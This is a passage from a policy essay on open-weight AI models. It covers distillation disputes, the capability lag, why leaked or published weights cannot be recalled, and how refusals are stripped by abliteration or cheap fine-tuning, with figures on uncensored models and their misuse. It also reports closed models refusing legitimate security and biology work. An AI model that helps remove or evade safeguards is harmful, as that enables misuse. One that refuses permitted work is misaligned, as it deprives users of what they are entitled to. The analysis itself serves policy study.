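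The alleged volumes have grown since. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks, according to CyberScoop. In September, it accused Moonshot of 23 million between May and July, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. For some of these, Moonshot allegedly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude without telling them, then trained on the replies. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation at the end of September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

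Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which Anthropic also accused, did not respond to questions, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the American allegations as groundless and called distillation a common practice that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

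When the White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models to make Kimi K3, several researchers outside the companies were sceptical, pointing out that there was no public evidence (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell.

No independent party has published server logs or training data that would confirm or refute the allegations. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also uses the allegations to argue for chip controls. But they are the only ones who can see the traffic, and their accounts of it are detailed. They have a harder time knowing what the accused companies did with the answers, or how much the answers improved the resulting models.

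CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges in the February allegation contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. MiniMax's alleged share of the exchanges would contain many times that. At the same rate, the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would contain 1 to 4 billion tokens, which could have been useful but seems too little to account for DeepSeek's success.

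Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The evidence is limited. For example, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but the institute used other methods besides distillation. In the invented example where both companies double their spending, a fourfold saving in compute would cut the lag from 15 months to 6.

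No one has directly measured how many months distillation saves. According to CNAS, that would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, but the data are unavailable and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* comes closest to an estimate. It suggested in November 2026 that the lag of Chinese models could grow from three to six months to nine months if defences against distillation held them back. That would mean distillation saves three to six months. However, the article does not show how it reached the nine-month figure, and chip restrictions are tightening at the same time, which could also widen the lag.

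### Forces that lengthen the lag

Leaders can lengthen the lag by increasing their spending faster than followers do. In the example, if only the leader doubled its budget each year, the follower would take about eight months longer to match each year's frontier than the previous year's. In three years, OpenAI's training costs rose from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4. Capital spending by the largest data-centre companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch's best guess in April was that Chinese developers had so far kept pace with the growth in compute, which would explain why the lag had changed so little, but that they might now fall further behind. Leaders may also pull ahead by using their best models to speed up their research.

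American export controls are meant to widen that difference by keeping the best AI chips out of China. Chinese developers have got around them by smuggling chips and renting computers in other countries. The US Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on renting. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips, and the controls may matter less once China can make enough good chips of its own. The controls also don't slow open-weight developers in America.

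Closed developers can also keep their strongest models internal or limit them to selected customers, which prevents distillers from training on their outputs. Doing so costs the developer sales, so a company under commercial pressure is unlikely to do it for long without another reason.

Defences against distillation let a developer sell access while making the answers less useful to rivals. Anthropic checks accounts more strictly, uses classifiers to detect coordinated traffic, and has made Claude's reasoning harder to extract. By October it said that early evidence showed the data distillers collected had fallen by around 90% to 99%, and that it often banned their accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. But according to IBTimes UK, The Information reported, citing anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had looser defences.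 If the report is right, one company's defences mostly send distillers to another, and only comparable protection at every leading developer will hold them back.

### Why developers publish weights, and why they stop

The lag also depends on which companies publish their best weights. A developer that publishes gives up revenue it could have earned by charging for access, because anyone may run the model and sell the service. Companies that do so have grown very large. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

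In return, the developer gets users it might not otherwise have attracted. Executives told Axios for *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that businesses have turned to open-weight models because the leading closed ones cost too much for everyday work, and that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that outside developers would also improve Meta's models and that public scrutiny would make them safer.

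A company that is behind gives up less by publishing its model's weights, because few customers would pay high prices for the model anyway. Developers should therefore become more reluctant to publish as they approach the frontier, but the record is mixed. Epoch AI saw signs in April 2026 that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases as its models improved. Meta, however, began to move away from open releases when it was further behind, after Llama 4 had disappointed. It reportedly planned to keep its next model, codenamed Avocado, closed, and then said it would "eventually" offer open versions. Baidu moved towards open releases, publishing the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success with R1.

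So many companies now publish capable open-weight models that the supply would continue if any one of them stopped. If Moonshot stopped, the lag would increase to that of the next-best open-weight developer. The lag would grow much more if several developers decided at about the same time that they could earn more from closed models.

### The lag to a home computer

Ordinary people can run such models on their own machines only after a further lag. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed models with the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming graphics card. The card's memory limits the size of the model. A top card of that generation, the RTX 5090, had 32 gigabytes, enough for a model with about 40 billion parameters if the user compresses each to about half a byte and leaves some room for the text being processed. Kimi K3's weights take up nearly 50 times that card's memory.

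The lag was about 6 months on a general index, 7 on each of two exam-style benchmarks, and 12 on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

Distillation also helps here, because a developer can use it to put much of a large model's skill into a model that fits on a good home computer, though much less into a very small one. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs, one with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. One with 1.5 billion parameters solved 28.9%.

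Epoch's list of work on open-weight models showed no newer estimate by the end of October 2026. Mozilla's September comparison is more recent but gives the gap in points rather than months. The gap for a single processor was more than twice the gap for a whole server, so the lag for a single processor is probably much longer too. *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, an essay from June 2026, forecasts that computers costing a few thousand dollars will match Mythos Preview on benchmarks by 2029 and in practice 6 to 12 months later. That would be a lag of around three years, far longer than Epoch's estimate, though the forecast extrapolates from trends that could easily change.

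### Whether the lag could approach zero

In the example, the lag disappears only if the follower gets as much from its budget as the leader gets from one ten times as large. Distillation could make up part of the difference, but it mainly helps a follower approach the model it learns from, which has to be available first. To eliminate the lag, followers would need their own breakthroughs, or leaders would have to lose their compute advantage.

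The lag would also close if the leaders slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask how quickly Chinese developers would catch up in that case. That depends on how much of their progress comes from their own compute, staff and data, and how much from American models and chips. A follower that relied mostly on distillation would slow down soon after the leaders did.

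Another possibility is that extra compute stops improving models much. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2026) expects cheap models to converge on the best ones for this reason. Something similar has happened with programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. In the example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would still be 25 months behind, but its models would perform almost as well as the leader's, and most measurements would show no lag.

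Even a small lead in performance can matter. Pilz and colleagues point out that capabilities can appear suddenly after a small gain in performance, and that a slight advantage can decide a direct contest. Hacking is such a contest, and the jump in cyber capability in April 2026 shows little sign of diminishing returns.

A trend described by Cloutier and colleagues suggests that the lag could disappear. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. That time has roughly halved from one era to the next, to 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 months for the current generation, which can carry out long tasks such as programming. An industry executive told NDTV that there would soon be no gap.

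But three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the choice of eras affects the result. The measure also covers only the time until an open-weight model matches the first closed model of an era, and by then the leaders have usually released better ones. Each era began when a closed developer moved ahead again. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, mainly because of export controls and the difficulty of making enough chips in China. It considers the longer term too uncertain to predict.

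## Why published weights cannot be recalled

The lag for any capability ends when someone publishes weights that have it. The argument's second premise is that nobody can reverse publication, and people on both sides of the policy debate accept it. Özcan and colleagues, who want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, say that released models cannot be recalled. The companies that signed NVIDIA's letter against a ban say that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

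Recalling a model would mean getting every copy deleted or disabled. Controlling it is a weaker aim and a matter of degree. It means making the model harder to find, more expensive to run or riskier to misuse. Control is often still possible when recall is hopeless, but the people who have that control change as the files move from one computer to another.

### From upload to private server

A model's weights are ordinary files, which the developer typically uploads to Hugging Face. Before the upload, the developer can stop the release on its own. Afterward, both the developer and Hugging Face can remove the files from the site and see how often people download them. Some developers require people to register first, so they know who wanted a copy but not why.

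Each download is a complete copy that works without contacting the developer, even after the developer deletes the original page. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* explains that the developer has no access to the data of someone who runs the model on their own hardware.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can upload it to another site, creating a mirror. That site's operator can take the mirror down if somebody reports it, but BitTorrent has no such operator. It splits a file into pieces, and each person who downloads the file also sends pieces to others. Anyone who has a short code computed from the file's contents can look for people who have the pieces. Deleting a web page that lists the code does not stop the exchange, which takes place between users' own computers. The developer could join the exchange and record participants' internet addresses, but it would then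 have to identify them through their internet providers and pursue each one in whatever country they live.

People also make compressed copies. Quantization stores each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with a modest loss of quality. Pruning removes some of the weights. Neither requires new training data, according to NTIA's *AI Model Weights*. Compression also changes the contents of the file, so a site that searches only for exact copies of the original will miss it. Nobody else sees when someone compresses a model at home, so the first outsider who could object is the operator of a site where that person shares the result.

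Further training produces a derivative, a new model that may have a new name and different behaviour. Alibaba's Qwen models are the basis of roughly 40% of new derivatives on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. People usually name the model they started from because doing so attracts users, but they don't have to. Others can compress, mirror and retrain the derivative, so removing a popular model would require finding a growing number of files that differ from the original and from each other.

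The last step is to run the model on a private server. Hugging Face did this itself in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into its systems during a test of their hacking skill. Uren (2026) describes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* how the company tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, whose safeguards blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to anyone. An attacker who ran GLM-5.2 the same way would have had just as much privacy, because only the owner of a private machine sees what the model does. A cloud company that rents out machines knows who is paying and how many processors they use, but it normally doesn't read what they ask the model.

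When someone runs a model on a private server, its developer cannot monitor how it is used and has no account to ban. The developer can publish a version with better safeguards, but only people who choose to install it will get them, and someone misusing the old version has no reason to switch. The developer also cannot withdraw the model the way Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, which it disabled for every customer in June 2026.

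A developer still controls its next model. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that Chinese developers' power comes from this control, because countries that build on their models will want the next release. This gives a developer some influence over governments and companies that need to stay up to date, but very little over a person whose current copy is already good enough for an attack.

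### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its first large language model family, only to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. The family had four models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters. A week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the anonymous message board 4chan, as *Runaway LLaMA* recounts. Several torrents were soon available, and someone asked Meta on its GitHub page to add a link to one of them, CyberScoop reported.

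Meta responded with copyright claims. American law largely protects websites from liability if they promptly remove material when a copyright owner complains, which encourages them to comply. Hugging Face's staff posted a notice on one page saying that Meta had asked for its removal and inviting both parties to comment publicly (osanseviero, *Legal issue(s)*). Vice reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users against uploading the weights.

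The largest publicly recorded removal took place on GitHub. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) complained about a repository called llama-dl and alleged that most or all of other users' copies of it infringed to the same extent. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. One notice could therefore reach hundreds of pages because a single company runs the site. The notice covered pages that hosted the model or helped people download it, so the count does not show how many copies of the weights GitHub removed, if any.

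Meta could not recall LLaMA's weights once they had leaked onto BitTorrent. In June, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that BitTorrent had made the full model available to anyone in the world, without monitoring or oversight. They asked what Meta had done to track the model's distribution and use, and whether it had considered giving researchers access through an API instead. They also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA and taken down shortly after release. The researchers could shut down the chatbot they hosted, but this did not remove the leaked LLaMA weights from circulation.

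The takedowns probably made LLaMA harder to find on the big sites and warned companies that using the leaked copy carried a legal risk, but they didn't stop determined people from getting it. Within about a year and a half, Meta was publishing the weights of much stronger models itself, which probably reduced interest in the leaked files more than its takedown notices did.

### Mistral's torrent

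Mistral chose to release Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent first. According to *Mixtral of experts* (Willison, 2023), the company posted a link to an 87-gigabyte torrent on Twitter on 8 December 2023 without explanation, then published a full description three days later. The first people to download the model therefore had it before Mistral said what it was.

Mistral also gave up most of its legal means of limiting the copies. Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023) announced the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. Mistral cannot revoke that licence from people who keep to its terms. Meta could claim that the copies of LLaMA were unauthorised, but Mistral had authorised the copies of Mixtral in advance. Mistral wanted the model to spread, so this is not an example of a failed recall.

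Extra copies of a model arise easily. One Hugging Face user made a new torrent from the site's copy because downloads there were sometimes slow, as the user explained in *Torrent File for AI Model Download*. A model can therefore end up in places a ban cannot reach even when nobody is trying to evade one.

Torrents are not permanent, however, because new users can't finish the download if nobody with a complete copy stays online. In comments that NTIA quotes, GitHub pointed out that most of what people post online remains obscure, and that platforms strongly influence what becomes widely available. LLaMA and Mixtral spread quickly because many people wanted them. A less popular model might be quite hard to find after the main sites removed it, even if some copies survived on private disks.

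### What others can still do

Hosting platforms can remove copies, as GitHub did. Cloud companies can check who their customers are and refuse some of them. A developer can influence such companies through its licence. Sharma reports that the licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. The clause seems commercial, but a developer could use a similar one to make hosts screen requests.

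Licence enforcement also works to some extent against people who publish under a known name. Techyon reproduces an account of a project that distributed altered versions of Meta's Llama models, then removed them all from its own repositories after a company acting for Meta served it with a legal notice. Anyone who had already downloaded one would still have it. NTIA notes that licence restrictions can be hard to enforce, and they have least effect on people who work anonymously or intend to commit an offence much more serious than breaching a licence.

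Prosecutors can charge someone with fraud or computer intrusion whatever software the person used, so they don't need to control the model. According to Uren, a British court in July 2026 sentenced two members of the hacking group Scattered Spider to five and a half years each for breaching Transport for London's network in 2024. The case had no reported connection with AI, but it illustrates how long prosecution can take. A sentence two years after the crime may deter other hackers, but it is much less useful against someone who wants to start a pandemic and doesn't expect to face a court.

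### A ban enforced on hosts and clouds

MacCarthy (2026) thinks these remaining controls are strong enough to support a ban. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published by Tech Policy Press, he opposes a general ban on open-weight models but wants the government to test them for safety and outlaw those that fail. To the objection that people would download an outlawed model anyway, he replies that they would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. He expects a ban to drive the model underground, where ordinary companies and users would avoid it. He compares this with gun control, which he says has greatly improved public safety without disarming every criminal.

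The claim that users would need one of these services is too strong. People downloaded LLaMA and Mixtral through BitTorrent, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them without a cloud company. The comparison with guns also has a weakness, because a gun owner can't copy a gun as easily as someone can copy model weights. His other examples, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, are closer comparisons because they also involve files. Laws against those files have pushed them off most large sites but have not eliminated them.

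An incomplete ban can still be worth having. How much it helps depends on how many people it takes to do the harm. If thousands of people use a model for fraud and a ban deters most of them, fraud from that model should fall. A ban offers much less protection against an attack that one capable person could carry out, since that person would be among the most willing to look for a surviving copy. Models that help with bioweapons, which governments have the most reason to outlaw, pose this second kind of danger.

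MacCarthy concedes that the real enforcement problem is with facilities, companies and customers abroad, which American law can barely reach. That is a large concession, because the strongest open-weight models come mostly from Chinese developers, who now publish on Hugging Face, an American company, but could host the files at home. Foreign servers may not need American chips either. Sharma reports that eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's newest model running on their hardware the day it was released in spring 2026.

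Export controls would not close this gap either. Just Security argues that applying them to open models would defeat the purpose of open release by forcing developers to check every user, and would do little about misuse inside the country. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, is more hopeful and thinks they can still work at the right chokepoints, even though the developer has lost control. Sharma doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful in the United States. The restrictions Congress has passed, such as an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems, concern the government's own use and do not stop anyone else from using the models.

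MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China, which he considers feasible for narrow, technical risks that both countries share. China may have its own reasons to act, and both Sharma and Uren mention reports that Beijing is considering export controls on its developers' most advanced weights. Cooperation could prevent some releases, which would be far more effective than trying to remove copies afterwards. NTIA likewise expects restrictions to work best on models that have not yet spread widely. But it is hard to know which models to restrict. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) warns that evidence of danger may appear only after a model with the dangerous capability has been developed or released.

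MacCarthy's proposal would therefore give the government some control over how published models are used, mostly by law-abiding companies and casual users. It would not amount to a recall, and it would be weakest where a single copy is enough to cause a disaster.

### Size as a partial brake

The largest models are harder to run privately because their weights have to fit in a computer's memory. The space they need is

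memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026) and *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) both give this figure. SemiAnalysis quotes it from the model's documentation, which also describes a format that stores weights in 4 bits. All of this ultimately comes from Moonshot, but the size of the published files is consistent with it. Mozilla gives that size as 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter, and the format needs slightly more than 4 bits because it also stores scaling factors for groups of weights.

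At exactly 4 bits each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, or 1,400 gigabytes. NVIDIA's H200, a processor common in data centres, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3 needs at least ten of them. The same calculation for some smaller models gives:

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits each | H200 processors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, smallest version | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 32 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
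| LLaMA, largest version | 65 billion | 32.5 GB | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 10 |

Ten processors is a minimum for Kimi K3. The actual files would need twelve, and the model also needs memory for the text it is working on. A standard server holds eight of these processors, so in practice a user would want at least two servers. Mozilla's configuration has 64 processors. Few individuals own this much hardware, but the smallest LLaMA fits easily on an ordinary laptop.

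But a user can rent the processors. Assuming each costs $3 an hour, two servers with eight processors each would cost $48 an hour, which a small criminal group could afford for several days. NTIA correctly notes that large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands can reach them, but the operator has to know what to look for. A customer who rents two servers looks much like any other business customer, and the operator would have to inspect the machines to find out which model is on them.

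A company that runs an open-weight model and sells access through an API has more control over how the model is used. It receives every request, so it can screen requests and ban users, much as the developer of a closed model can. This protection ends when a user moves to a less careful host or rents a machine to run the model on.

A patient user may not need so many processors. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. Of its 896 specialised parts, or experts, 16 are active at a time, along with two that are always in use. The rest can be kept in slower, cheaper memory, which makes the model run much more slowly. The delay matters little to someone who wants a single answer about a pathogen, but it matters a great deal for autonomous hacking, where AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens per run. At an assumed five tokens a second, such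 a run would take more than seven months, though it would be shorter if some of those tokens were input, which computers process faster than output.

Smaller derivatives, such as the distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 in the table, make size even less of a barrier because they fit on a gaming graphics card. Users can make such a version without the developer's help. They only need to rent the large model long enough to generate the training examples, and they can then share the result as easily as any other small file. The smaller model is generally less capable than the original, and the gap is probably wider on long, difficult tasks than on exam questions. For a model as large as Kimi K3, size therefore mainly delays private use by people with little money, and it delays long hacking operations more than requests for information.

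## How safety training is removed from open weights

A private copy of an open-weight model may still refuse requests, as its developer trained it to. Removing these refusals once took time and expertise. By May 2026, a journalist could do it in minutes with a free tool, and other people had published thousands of models without refusals.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

Safety training leaves most of what a model learned in pretraining in place, so someone who wants harmful answers only has to stop the model from refusing. This is a much smaller change than teaching it new information.

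*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews research on how small a part of a model controls refusal. A 2024 study of 13 chat models found that refusal depended largely on a single signal in each model's internal calculations. Suppressing the signal suppressed refusals, and adding it produced them. Another study estimated that the weights critical to safety make up about 3% of a model and are separate from those that make it useful. Other evidence suggests that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, so a tampered model may still register a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Researchers disagree about whether refusal depends on one signal or several, but either way it seems to involve only a small part of the model.

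People remove refusals either by training the model further on examples in which it complies, or by editing the weights directly, which is known as abliteration. Neither method has to cost much. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which less than $200 of further training cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to roughly 1%. Hadley, who runs the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, adds that removal gets harder as models get larger, but that researchers have demonstrated it on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.

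In May 2026, the Financial Times and the AI safety company Alice tried removing safety training from open-weight models, as reported in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The newspaper removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model gave the lethal dose of a poison, which the original had refused to give. This answer is good evidence that the refusals were gone but weak evidence that the model was dangerous, since toxicology references also give lethal doses. Google responded that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models". Meta declined to comment.

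Young tried removing safety training from five pairs of older and newer models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and found that the newer models were not generally more resistant. They kept more of their refusals in some families and fewer in others, and the result depended heavily on the removal technique. On average, the ten original models refused 80% of 972 harmful prompts, and Young's 42 altered versions refused 31.5%. Eight altered versions that other people had already published refused only 6.4%. Young limited the effort spent on each model, so the 31.5% does not show how many refusals would remain after a more patient attack.

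### How much capability is lost

Tampering can damage a model and make it less useful to an attacker, but the measured losses on smaller models are mostly slight. Hadley warns that the outcome is uncertain for the largest models. Young compared scores before and after tampering on five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and programming. The average change per model ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9 across 42 altered models. Four of the public versions refused less than Young's best versions of the same models, and their average scores stayed within one point of the originals.

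A variant that Young ran as a separate check was an exception, lowering one model's score by 21 points and another's by 8. The study is a preprint by a single author, and its benchmarks don't test the long, multi-step work that a hacking operation requires. Small errors that hardly affect a benchmark score might add up over hundreds of steps.

Removing refusals does not make a model more skilled. Young cites a study in which removing them raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another study, tampered programming models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into code, but how often they succeeded depended on their size. In Young's own results for the larger models, a second classifier judged only about three quarters of the non-refusals harmful. Judging a tampered model by how rarely it refuses therefore overstates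 how much usable help it gives.

### How many altered models there are

Published counts of uncensored models differ widely, mainly because they include different things. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used software to pick out uncensored models from more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched by keyword, then used an AI model to sort the results and separate originals from repackaged copies. NPR's figure, in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, covers only abliterated models. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the tool that the Financial Times used, gave a figure for models made with that tool.

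| Source | Date or period | Models included | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | to March 2025 | uncensored models on Hugging Face | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | repackaged copies of them | 8,164 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | abliterated models on Hugging Face | over 6,000, against about 600 in 2024 |
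| Weidmann, in The Irish Times | May 2026 | models made with his tool | over 3,500 (self-reported) |

These counts overlap, so adding them would count many models twice. Lin and colleagues' total also includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that never had refusals to remove. Nobody checked 10a Labs' sorting against human judgement, and some of its 3,471 originals may be mislabelled.

The growth in the number of originals is clearer than the total. 10a Labs found about 89 new originals a month before Weidmann released his tool in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The tool accounted for just over half of the new models, which implies that it had produced roughly 800 of the originals in 10a Labs' data by early March. Weidmann's figure of over 3,500 two months later may include copies or models that 10a Labs missed, as well as newer models.

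Weidmann also told the Financial Times that people had downloaded these models 13 million times, and that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Both claims are self-reported. Even if the download figure is accurate, the number of users could be lower or higher. One person may download several versions of a model, and automated systems can fetch the same file repeatedly. But one download can run a service for thousands of people, and the site's statistics don't include copies shared elsewhere.

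Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total. That average can mislead because Mistral's base model alone accounts for 20 million downloads.

### Models that hardly refused to begin with

Some dangerous tasks don't require removing a model's safety training. CAISI asked the unaltered GLM-5.2 thirty questions with an openly malicious purpose, such as how to evade a common security defence. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that required developing working attacks on known software flaws, which CAISI presented without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models.

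AISI describes its tests of open-weight models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but complied when AISI retried a few times. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

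Hacking is a hard case for safety training because defenders do much of the same work as attackers. A security team builds an attack on its own software to find out whether a flaw is serious, and its request to a model can look the same as a criminal's. The user's stated purpose also strongly affects whether models comply with requests on other topics. When Hadley's organisation put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, the models complied with 17% of the requests if the user stated a harmful aim and 42% if the user claimed to be a researcher.

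Some open-weight models did well on that test. Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked among the safest, along with Anthropic's Claude. But other people had removed the safety training from two of the 27 models, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Careful safety training can therefore make an open-weight model refuse such requests about as often as a closed one, but only for users who don't modify the weights.

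### The case for models without refusals

Safety training also blocks legitimate work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Closed models also refused to analyse the attack on Hugging Face's systems for the company. Removing safety training reduces these refusals. In Young's study, 41 of the 42 altered models refused significantly fewer of 350 harmless prompts than the originals did.

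Researchers and police have reasons to want such models. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counter-terrorism centre in Nebraska, told NPR that law enforcement might use one to simulate possible attacks. Evaluators, such as CAISI in its capability tests, also need answers from models that would normally refuse.

Weidmann compares AI to a search engine and objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable to ask it. He told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

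Companies now sell access to uncensored models, so customers no longer need the hardware to run one. Venice.ai offers them alongside mainstream models, at prices from $0.20 per million input tokens. 10a Labs reports that Venice commissioned one of its uncensored models from a well-known maker of such models, and that 77 software projects on GitHub use that model or Venice's API.

In September 2026, a Palo Alto start-up called Abliteration began offering a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, through a website and an API. The company advertises it for offensive security work that other models refuse. It told Gizmodo that its models will not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. It also claims that removing the refusals did not change GLM-5.3's reasoning and programming ability. Young's results make this claim plausible, but they come from much smaller models.

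One of Abliteration.ai's founders argues that defenders need to imitate attackers to "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Some security companies value uncensored models for simulating advanced attacks, while others prefer to train ordinary models further for the purpose. Critics expect people to use the service for harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations finds it alarming that American companies can sell dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

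The defenders' argument supports giving defenders access, but it doesn't justify giving everyone access. At launch the service had no robust identity checks, so it could not reliably distinguish security teams from attackers. Hugging Face's experience doesn't settle the matter either, because the company used GLM-5.2 with its safety training in place. It needed a model that refused less and ran on its own hardware, but it didn't need one that never refuses.

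Like any host, the company could later add identity checks and close accounts. But its service also lets people who could never have run a large model themselves use one without refusals.

Hadley's organisation tried to test the factual part of the comparison with search engines. For each request, it gathered what a competent person could find online in a similar time and graded how much further the model's answer went. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what was publicly available. This is evidence against the idea that models only repeat what a search would find, but it comes from a single organisation's pilot, and a model needed only one such answer to be counted among the 15.

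### Evidence of actual harm

The clearest documented harm is AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

There is plenty of evidence that people intend to misuse uncensored text models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend one, and its AI classifier labelled 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious because they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It labelled the rest ambiguous. A program's existence doesn't show that it works or that anyone has committed a crime with it.

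Reports of individual use are anecdotal. NPR describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing. It also describes a cybercrime forum user who recommended Weidmann's tool to someone who wanted to make scam calls. Hunter worries more about encouragement than information, because some altered models respond enthusiastically to plans for violence. Such encouragement might matter most for someone isolated, but nobody has measured how often it happens.

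Hadley's organisation has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI gave practical help. He does not say that any of them involved a model whose refusals had been removed. There is no documented attack in which such a model provided help that the attacker could not have got from a search engine or an ordinary chatbot.

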